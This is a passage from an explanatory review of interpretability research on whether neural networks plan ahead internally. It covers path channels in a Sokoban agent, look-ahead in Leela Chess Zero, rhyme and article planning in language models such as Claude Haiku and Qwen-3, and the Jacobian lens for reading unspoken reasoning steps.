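In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, which store future moves by their location on the board. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

Two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions are a problem for a map of this kind. The network handles this with separate channels for the short term, up to about ten moves ahead, and the long term. A long-term channel stores the later push, and the network transfers the stored value to a short-term channel once the agent has made the earlier push.

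Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the kernels to see how the network places the arrows. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and place the first arrows next to them. Others, called plan extension kernels, lengthen a route one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it.

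The small board below shows how this works. The agent can walk along the top and left side, and walls block the right side and bottom.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | | |
| **2** | | wall | |
| **3** | | wall | target |

The box can leave a1 to the right or downward. Only the route to the right leads to the target. In a simplified version of the network's method, the arrows spread like this:

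| Round | Going right from the box | Going down from the box | Going backward from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "right" on a1 | "down" on a1 | "down" on c2 |
| 1 | "right" on b1 | "down" on a2 | "down" on c1 |
| 2 | reaches c1 and joins the backward route | "right" on a3 | "right" on b1, already there |

The backward route starts at c2 because a box pushed down from there would land on the target. After two rounds, the arrows on a1, b1, c1 and c2 make a complete route of right, right, down, down.

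Meanwhile, the downward route has reached the wall on b3, where the "right" channel takes a negative value. The extension kernels spread negative values along a route just as they spread positive ones. The arrow on a3 therefore weakens first, then those on a2 and a1, so the network removes the blocked route starting from its far end.

The two arrows on a1 also compete, because short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square and the strongest suppresses the rest. As "down" loses support, "right" wins, and the agent pushes the box right. In the real network, these processes overlap and the values vary continuously.

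Taufeeque and colleagues followed a real case of this kind on a 20-by-20 board. The route spreading back from the target passed a fork, went up to a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative values then travelled back to the fork, and the route continued along the other branch. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network drew its route straight through it.

They repeated this intervention at places in 512 levels where an arrow had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. It kept the arrow from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, probably because negative values in the short-term channels also affect the competition between directions.

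### Does the agent depend on these channels?

Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute their values from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of the difference could have arisen because there are more path channels than other channels, so they also tested a random set of 37 path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

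The researchers also changed the agent's plan by editing the values in the box and agent channels. Across 10,000 moves, they tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing only the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing only the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included many moves in which it was.

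The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network failed on boards with long zigzag corridors if they were wider than 15 squares. The researchers saw that the values faded as a route got longer, so they multiplied by 1.2 the weights of the kernels that maintain the hidden state. The network could then solve zigzag boards up to 25 squares wide. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels.

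Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as part of a transition model because the kernels encode what a push does. If a box on a1 is pushed right, the kernel activates b1. The same weights apply at every other position on the board, and negative values at walls rule out pushes the game doesn't allow. No one gave the network these rules, so it must have learned them from the boards and rewards in its training.

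The kernels are only part of a transition model because they predict only where one box would go. A complete model would predict the whole board after each push, including the new positions of the agent and the other boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. The kernels also differ from the emulator in Grush's theory because they are part of the circuit that selects the moves, while the emulator is a separate component.

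### Does it compare plans?

A player might follow one line of moves to its end, or might work out several and choose the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the word "search" only for generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found little evidence that DRC(3,3) does this. They found no representation of each plan's value and no sign that several plans were active at once. The thinking time the network needed for a level was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. They had low confidence in this negative result because the network might search in a way that these tests would not detect.

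In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues revised part of the earlier account. On a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, they saw both routes in the path channels at the first tick. One was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two moves. When they removed the kernels through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold two plans at once, at least for a short time.

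However, the network does not seem to choose between routes by how much reward they would bring. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so a longer route earns less, but the strength of a route's activation doesn't reflect its length. To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. Normally the network takes short routes because they tend to connect first.

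A route's strength still depends on where it leads. Positive values spread from targets and negative values from obstacles, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given state. The network therefore evaluates its routes crudely, by whether they reach a target or hit an obstacle.

### The Sokoban network and the four tests

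An experiment by Bush and colleagues comes close to meeting the four tests for a rollout. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the network's hidden state, marking the squares on the short route "never" and adding a single arrow at the start of the long route. In the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the long route.

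The agent then usually followed the long route. For routes the agent had to walk, the intervention succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which of the three layers the researchers altered. For box routes, it succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30% of levels for walking routes and 4% to 32% for box routes.

DRC(3,3) thus represents squares that a box has not yet reached, and the square it activates depends on the direction of the push. It extends a route from one square to the next, so a false value at a wall changes the rest of the route. The finished route determines how the agent moves. On this evidence the network passes all four tests, although it rolls out the path of a box rather than a series of complete boards.

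The Sokoban network's rollout is also unusual because half of it runs backward, starting from the target and working out which push would have brought a box there. The backward half uses the same knowledge of what pushes do, but it derives an action from a desired result, so only the forward half strictly fits the definition of a rollout.

The process is covert. Even when the agent walks in circles to gain time, it isn't trying out the pushes in its plan.

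### A chess network that plays without search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search, which explores many possible lines of play. Researchers studying look-ahead remove the search and examine the part of the network that chooses moves. This part assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single forward pass. The version in the studies below is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Leela has since adopted stronger networks, and according to *Chessformer* (2026), engines that use them have outperformed groups of competitors that included Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess program.

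This network is a transformer with no recurrence within a move, so any chain of predictions has to fit into its 15 layers. It processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token. Each square therefore has its own activations, and researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

Leela's training makes its good moves hard to interpret. The network learned to reproduce how often a tree search had visited each move, so it was trained on the results of search without having to carry one out. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) makes the same point about a newer Leela network. Guez and colleagues had already asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should itself count as planning. On the definition used here, that depends on whether the network has learned to look ahead internally or instead recognises the kinds of position in which a search would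 favour a certain move.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tried to tell these apart. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller version of it doesn't, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best continuation. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

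If Leela looks ahead here, h4 should matter before any piece has gone there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly changed version of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They selected changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network. Then they patched activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time.

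They measured the effect in log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10, which is like a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the changed square and the square where the first move lands, even the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average when patched.

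This information has to get from the third move's square to the first move's square to affect the first move. Jenner and colleagues traced much of the transfer to a single attention head, L12H12. An attention head is a unit within a layer that copies information between positions, and this one has 4,096 connections, one for each pair of squares. Cutting just the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This effect was much larger than the effect of cutting the other 4,095 connections together.

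Other heads seem to handle how particular pieces move. Some connect squares a knight's move apart, and others follow the lines of bishops or rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of puzzles, blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, whereas blocking those for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses a piece's movement rules to work out what it would do from a square it hasn't reached.

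A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and left open whether Leela compares several.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. The signal for the seventh move was weak, and a probe predicted its square with low accuracy, though still better than on an untrained network.

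L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. It was more active in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, played a larger part in other lines. In longer puzzles, L12H12 responded to similar patterns of captures whether they came early or late. Cruz takes this to mean that the network has learned a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each move number.

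Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, in which Leela chose each move about half the time. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, so the later parts of both lines seem to affect the decision. This extends the 2024 study, which examined single lines, but it does not show that Leela assigns each line a value and compares the two.

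Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A pattern matcher could have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces makes h4 important. Patching h4 would then change its move, even if it had never worked out how a rook would get there.

### When look-ahead does not decide the move

A network can also find the right move but play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, discovered this by reading out Leela's preferred move after every layer. They passed each layer's activations directly to the output stage, skipping the layers in between. With this method, the network's playing rating is about 1,000 after layer 5, rises only slightly up to layer 10, then climbs steeply to 2,268 at the output.

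In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them. In 68.3%, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

To test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them and found evidence that it still occurred. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The connection in L12H12 still carried information that supported the correct move. In one puzzle, cutting this connection reduced the probability of that move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

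The network seems to discard the correct move very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, that move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only that layer's MLP could have overturned it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned prior, a general tendency that training had strengthened because it usually works. To look for one, they scored the moves favoured at each layer with measures of safety and attack from an older version of Stockfish. The early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, and the later ones increasingly favoured safe moves.

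Steering the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats led it to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports the idea that a preference for safety had overridden the correct answer. But the intervention was not very selective. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those for which no layer had found the answer, and it had 129 new failures. Puzzles often reward bold play, so part of the improvement may have come from making the network bolder in general rather than from restoring answers it had already found.

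The researchers tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the winning move rather than a quiet one. Its preference for safety more likely came from ordinary games, where safe moves are usually sound, and carried over to positions where they are mistakes.

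### Leela and the four tests

Leela represents future moves, and these representations affect which move it chooses. In forgotten puzzles the effect is too small to determine the move, but cutting attention head L12H12's connection still makes the correct move even less likely. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network has not looked ahead.

The evidence that Leela derives future states from candidate actions is less direct. The heads that follow each piece's movement rules could serve as part of a transition model. But the patching experiments measured changes in the first move. They did not test whether replacing a candidate first move inside the network changes the represented third move. That test would be equivalent to overwriting a square in the five-square agent.

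It is also uncertain whether Leela works out each future move from the one before. L12H12 appears to carry information to the first move's square directly from the squares of both the third and the fifth move. Earlier layers may have derived the fifth move from the third, or the network may have identified both squares separately. The studies of DRC(3,3) settle this question for that network by showing how each square activates the next. The evidence that Leela looks ahead is strong, but it does not fully establish a multi-step rollout.

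Neither network writes out its reasoning, so these results bear only on whether covert simulation occurs. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model, trained to play a game like noughts and crosses, that chose the best move on two boards after describing them incorrectly in its written reasoning. On the first, it wrote a plan that considered its opponent's reply, but gave the wrong number of pieces and the wrong contents for the rows. On the second, it wrote that there were two O pieces and one empty square, when there were one O and six empty squares. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model responds to features of the prompt and doesn't search internally from an accurate picture of the board.

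## Do language models choose words before they reach them?

To finish a rhyming couplet, a language model has to write a second line that makes sense and rhymes with the first. It could improvise, finding a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could use latent planning, choosing the last word first and building the line towards it.

### The rabbit couplet

The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, because the word fit both the rhyme and the subject.

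A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are a poor place to look for a word. Researchers instead train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with a much larger number of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. In the simplest kind, which imitates one MLP, the transcoder takes the MLP's input $h$ and computes

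$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $z$ lists the feature activations, nearly all of which are zero, and $\tilde h'$ approximates the MLP's output. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to stand for one thing. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and each can contribute to the output of every later MLP.

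Researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature raises the others and the final output. The result is a circuit, a diagram of the route from the prompt to a particular word. The method treats the model's attention patterns as fixed to simplify the calculation, so it misses any step in which a feature changes where the model attends. The diagram also describes the imitation of Haiku, which never matches Haiku exactly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested each circuit by intervening on Haiku itself.

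In the circuit for "rabbit", important features were active on the newline token, before the second line began. The ending "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit". When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the model ended the line with "green", which does not rhyme. Steering at any other position had no effect.

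The planned word also influenced words in the middle of the line. When Haiku wrote "like", the "rabbit" features were promoting features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time, usually with the rest of the sentence changed to fit. In one line, for example, moonlight now lit up "the path of a lone white rabbit".

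These experiments show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the other poems' rhymes, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. Of all the prompts they tried, their circuits gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter, and the published cases come from that quarter.

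### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the two halves of the rabbit result into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce the word at some later position, beyond the very next token.
2. *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to produce a context that prepares for the word.

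The second condition is harder to meet. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from naming the city. This would be forward planning. It would also be backward planning only if the representation of "Austin" caused the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

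### How a noun selects its article

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a small test of backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". Most nouns take "a", so a model that ignored the coming noun would do best by always writing "a".

Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 such descriptions to open Qwen-3 models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 14 billion weights (0.6B to 14B). In the 14B model's circuit for the example above, the description activates features for accounting and for words beginning "acc". These features activate "say an" features, which raise the probability of "an".

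A second task tested the choice of verb. If there were five dogs and four left, the model should write "there is" because the next word will be "1". The results on the rarer forms, "an" and "is", depended heavily on size:

| Qwen-3 model | "An" where the noun requires it | "Is" where the number requires it | Planning features active on "an" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never, always "a" | Fail | Seldom any |
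| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance | Far fewer when wrong than when right |
| 8B | More often | Always | Far fewer when wrong than when right |
| 14B | Over 80% | Always | Many, whether right or wrong |

When the small models wrote "are" where "is" was needed, they still got the arithmetic right and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then set the planning features to zero, which made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to do so. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed to choose "an" made it much more likely to do so, even in the 4B and 8B models, whereas boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a". The models apparently write "a" by default and need the planned noun only to override that default.

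A less interesting explanation for these results could be that the "accountant" feature happens to point in nearly the same direction as the output "an", and so raises its probability without any intermediate step. To check this, the researchers boosted the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through intermediate features such as "say an". A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing the article would not be a separate step, though this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

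The ability did not extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. The interventions worked better in Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "four *head* of cattle". Replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the other sentence's measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52.2% in the strongest. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piecemeal, with separate circuits for the tasks that matter most in training.

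### Couplets in Qwen-3

An article comes just one word before its noun, but the rabbit couplet suggested planning across a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this longer-range planning in Qwen-3 using 985 opening lines.

The larger models use a circuit that is mostly active late in the second line, and they begin that line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that track the approaching line break cause the model to attend back to the last word of the first line. This brings forward features for the rhyming sound, which then promote a word that fits. For example, after a first line ending in "stayed", the 14B model used this circuit to end the second with "laid".

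To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since even the 14B model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

The researchers also tested for backward planning, meaning whether the model had written the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme. They took a line the model had written under steering and one it had written normally, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model complete both. If the steered line had been written to suit the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it, but it was equally likely to do so after either line. With steering turned off, the model still ended the steered line with the original rhyme nearly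 60% of the time. Steering had changed words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't prepare for the new ending.

There were signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature such as "say night" was active a few words early, before the model wrote "in the night". Adding these features to simple stories sometimes produced phrases that fitted the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted to it.

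Both kinds of planning improved with model size in Qwen-3, and forward planning improved first. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so their weak planning across a line is not good evidence about what the largest models do.

### A conflicting result

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models, and reported both kinds of planning in all of them, though it was weaker in the smaller ones.

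They used no transcoder. For each of ten rhyme sounds they collected 85 opening lines and averaged the model's activations at the end of the line. The steering vector from one sound to another is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 1.5:

$$s_{1\to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar h_2 - \bar h_1)$$

Adding this vector at a single token changed the rhyme in every model and often changed the middle of the line too. After a line ending in "brick", for example, Gemma-2 9B wrote that a house had stood for years "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

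A test for backward planning removed the first line and the last word of the second, so the model had to complete the second line with no sign that it came from a poem. In all 23 models, the replacement word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the replacement word had the steered rhyme sound at a similar rate.

A difference in steering could explain why the two tests disagree. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden a small contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues removed the steering, so even slight preparation could show up. But their result could also have a simpler cause. Lines that end in the same sound may share subjects, as "night" and "light" do, and a vector averaged over such lines would encode the subject as well as the sound.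 The model might then write about darkness and lamps, which would make "night" a likely ending even if the model chose none of the earlier words to reach it.

Maar and colleagues also tested articles, using questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering towards one answer shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models, including small ones. This is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen-3 models, because a strong artificial signal can trigger a mechanism that the model's own activity is too weak to trigger.

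### Where the rhyme is stored

Haiku's plan appeared on the newline token, which suggests another way to distinguish planning from improvisation. The last word of the first line has to carry information about its own sound, so a model can improvise a rhyme by attending back to that word at the end of the second line. If the model has already prepared something at the newline, it started working on the rhyme before writing the second line.

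In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) searched for such planning sites in Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes that used the activations at the first word of the second line. They found no such result in ordinary text, where probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

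They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or in "fear". The researchers copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". Copying the activations at the last word of the first line worked well in most models, which then wrote endings such as "and hoped that someone would appear". This is weak evidence of planning, because copying activations at that word has much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt.

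Patching at the newline had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3 27B, where it produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (confidence interval 48% to 78%). In that model, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads do nearly all of the transfer. Changing only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme in 57% of attempts. These estimates are based on five pairs of prompts.

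In the other models, then, the probes had detected information at the newline that the models did not use. Maar and colleagues had likewise found that steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma-3 27B and Gemma-2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Even in these models, the experiments changed only a rhyme sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found features for particular words at the newline in Haiku.

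### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues, who found that Gemma-2-2B improvised its answer to the carrot line, used criteria that work for any text. They count a feature as planning for a later word if it meets two requirements. First, the word must rank among the top candidates when the researchers convert the feature's direction in the activations into scores for tokens. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the output.

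They applied these criteria to the first 60 problems in a standard programming set that the model solved correctly, and found a mixture of planning and improvisation, sometimes within one solution. In one problem, the program had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the first line of code, a feature already pointed towards "sort". Suppressing it made the model start with a different variable and write a program that failed the tests. The version of Gemma without instruction training solved the problems that needed only improvisation but did worse on those involving planning. Instruction training therefore seems to have strengthened an ability the model already had.

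Some of the other cases are less convincing. In one, the model had to find the $n$-th tetrahedral number and used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The researchers traced a plan for the "2" in this formula to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the prompt. Activations that early in the model hold little beyond the identity of the current word, so the feature is unlikely to represent a decision about the formula. Suppressing it did switch the model to a different, incorrect method. But a feature can meet both requirements without being a plan, because suppressing it can disturb information that later steps depend on.

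### The dispute over decoded future text

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a weaker test for planning in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They count a model as planning its response if a probe on the prompt can predict properties of that response better than a simple baseline. Their probes could predict how long an answer would be, how many steps a solution would take, which animal a story would introduce, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be correct. The probes also worked to some extent on new sets of prompts.

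A probe can predict features of a response from the prompt even if the model has no plan. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe could predict length from the type of question alone. It could also predict whether an answer will be right from the difficulty of the question. Dong and colleagues left for future research whether the representations they found influence the response.

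Hanna and Ameisen have since used patching to test for this influence in the animal stories and mostly found none. They add that little in the stories leads up to the animal anyway. A sentence about "a small, curious fox" would suit many other animals, so backward planning would have had almost no effect on the wording.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The probes were much more accurate than the models. Estimates from models without instruction training were nearly unrelated to the actual length, and estimates from instruction-trained models were only slightly better. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models had a plan they could not report. But if the probes were detecting the type of question, the models may not have had a plan to report.

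Future text might also be decodable because of breadcrumbs, the features that help with the next token and happen to help later. To measure how much they matter compared with pre-caching, the 2024 experiments in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* changed how networks learn. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the prediction error. Separated by position, that direction comes from

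$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$. The terms with $j$ greater than $i$ reward the network for computing something at one position that reduces errors at later ones. "Myopic" training leaves these terms out, so the network has no incentive to prepare.

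In an artificial task designed to require preparation, myopic networks did little better than always answering zero, while normally trained networks solved it almost perfectly. On real text the difference was small. A 124-million-weight GPT-2 reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a network that could not use earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore came from breadcrumbs, at least in a model of that size.

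This comparison averages over ordinary text, in which few words depend on a rhyme several words away. A model could plan in those rare places and still show only a small average difference. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the training task also matters. The computation before the first output carried information mainly about the next few tokens in models trained on text from an artificial grammar, but also carried a good deal about much later tokens in models trained to find long paths. Although this is still evidence from decoding, it shows that next-token training can produce representations with information about distant tokens when the task requires it.

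### A planned word and the four tests

For a language model, writing a token is an action, and the resulting state is the text so far. In the rabbit couplet, Haiku represents part of a future state, the last word of the line, and this representation affects the words it writes before then. The planned word therefore passes the first and fourth tests for a rollout.

It does not pass the second test, which requires the model to derive the future state from a candidate action. Haiku derived "rabbit" from the sound of "grab it", and probably also from the carrot. Nothing in the circuit starts from a possible next word, such as "His", and predicts what ending it would lead to. None of these studies tried replacing one such word with another inside the network to see whether the predicted ending changed, which would be a suitable experiment.

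The third test requires a chain of predicted states. The circuit for "rabbit" has several steps, from a sound to candidate words to a final choice, but they are steps in an inference about what rhymes. They do not represent the line as it would stand after one more word, then after two.

Haiku's backward planning settles less in advance than the Sokoban network's plan does, although it may look similar to the part of that network's method that works back from the target towards the box. The Sokoban network fills in every square along the route, so its plan includes the moves in between. Haiku's "rabbit" features favour a comparison, but the model still has to find the remaining words as it writes. The planned word is a target for the line and a constraint on it, like the five-square agent's internal signal for "end up on 5".

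## Which unspoken reasoning steps can be read inside a language model?

A language model that continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has probably identified the animal first, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This step would happen within a forward pass, so "spider" should be present for a while in the residual stream.

A probe could check for "spider", but only if researchers already suspected it was there and had trained the probe to find it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which doesn't require researchers to guess the word in advance. It converts an activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation would make the model more likely to say, on average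 across contexts. The researchers used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### From an activation to a list of words

A tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and one token position passes through the remaining layers and shifts the stream's final-layer values at that position and later ones. For a change this small, the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions.

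The Jacobian for a single prompt depends heavily on what that prompt asks. In the question about legs, strengthening "spider" should make the model more likely to say "8". In a story about a spider in a bath it probably wouldn't, but in both contexts it should make the model more likely to say "spider" sooner or later. To isolate this general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

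$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p,\, t,\, u \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial y_u}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $y_u$ is the top of the stream at position $u$, where $u$ is either $t$ or a later position. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs of positions and over the passages $p$. The researchers compute one matrix per layer once and can then apply it to any prompt.

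To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and pass the result to the model's own output stage:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the fixed matrix that normally converts the stream after the last layer into scores for the next token. The function norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the tokens with the highest probabilities.

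The same matrices give every token in the vocabulary a direction of its own at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Researchers can use these vectors to replace one concept with another. They measure how much of the "spider" vector and how much of the "ant" vector an activation contains, then exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two vectors. Its pseudoinverse, $V^{\dagger}$, gives the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else in it would stay the same.

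Two older methods also turn activations into words. The logit lens passes an activation straight to the output stage, much as Sandmann and colleagues did when they read Leela's preferred move after every layer. It works well near the top of a language model but often produces meaningless fragments lower down. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, and it does this so well that it tends to skip the steps in between. On one prompt, which the model completed with "red" by way of "Mars", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, so a layer's number gives its depth as a percentage.)

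### The size of the J-space

The J-space is the set of points you can reach by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Researchers limit the number because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so with enough J-lens vectors they could reproduce almost any activation.

Gurnee and colleagues arrived at the limit of 25 by rebuilding activations from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 vectors. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

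Its contents are meaningful only between about layers 38 and 92. Below that range the readouts are mostly noise, and above it they show the token the model is about to write.

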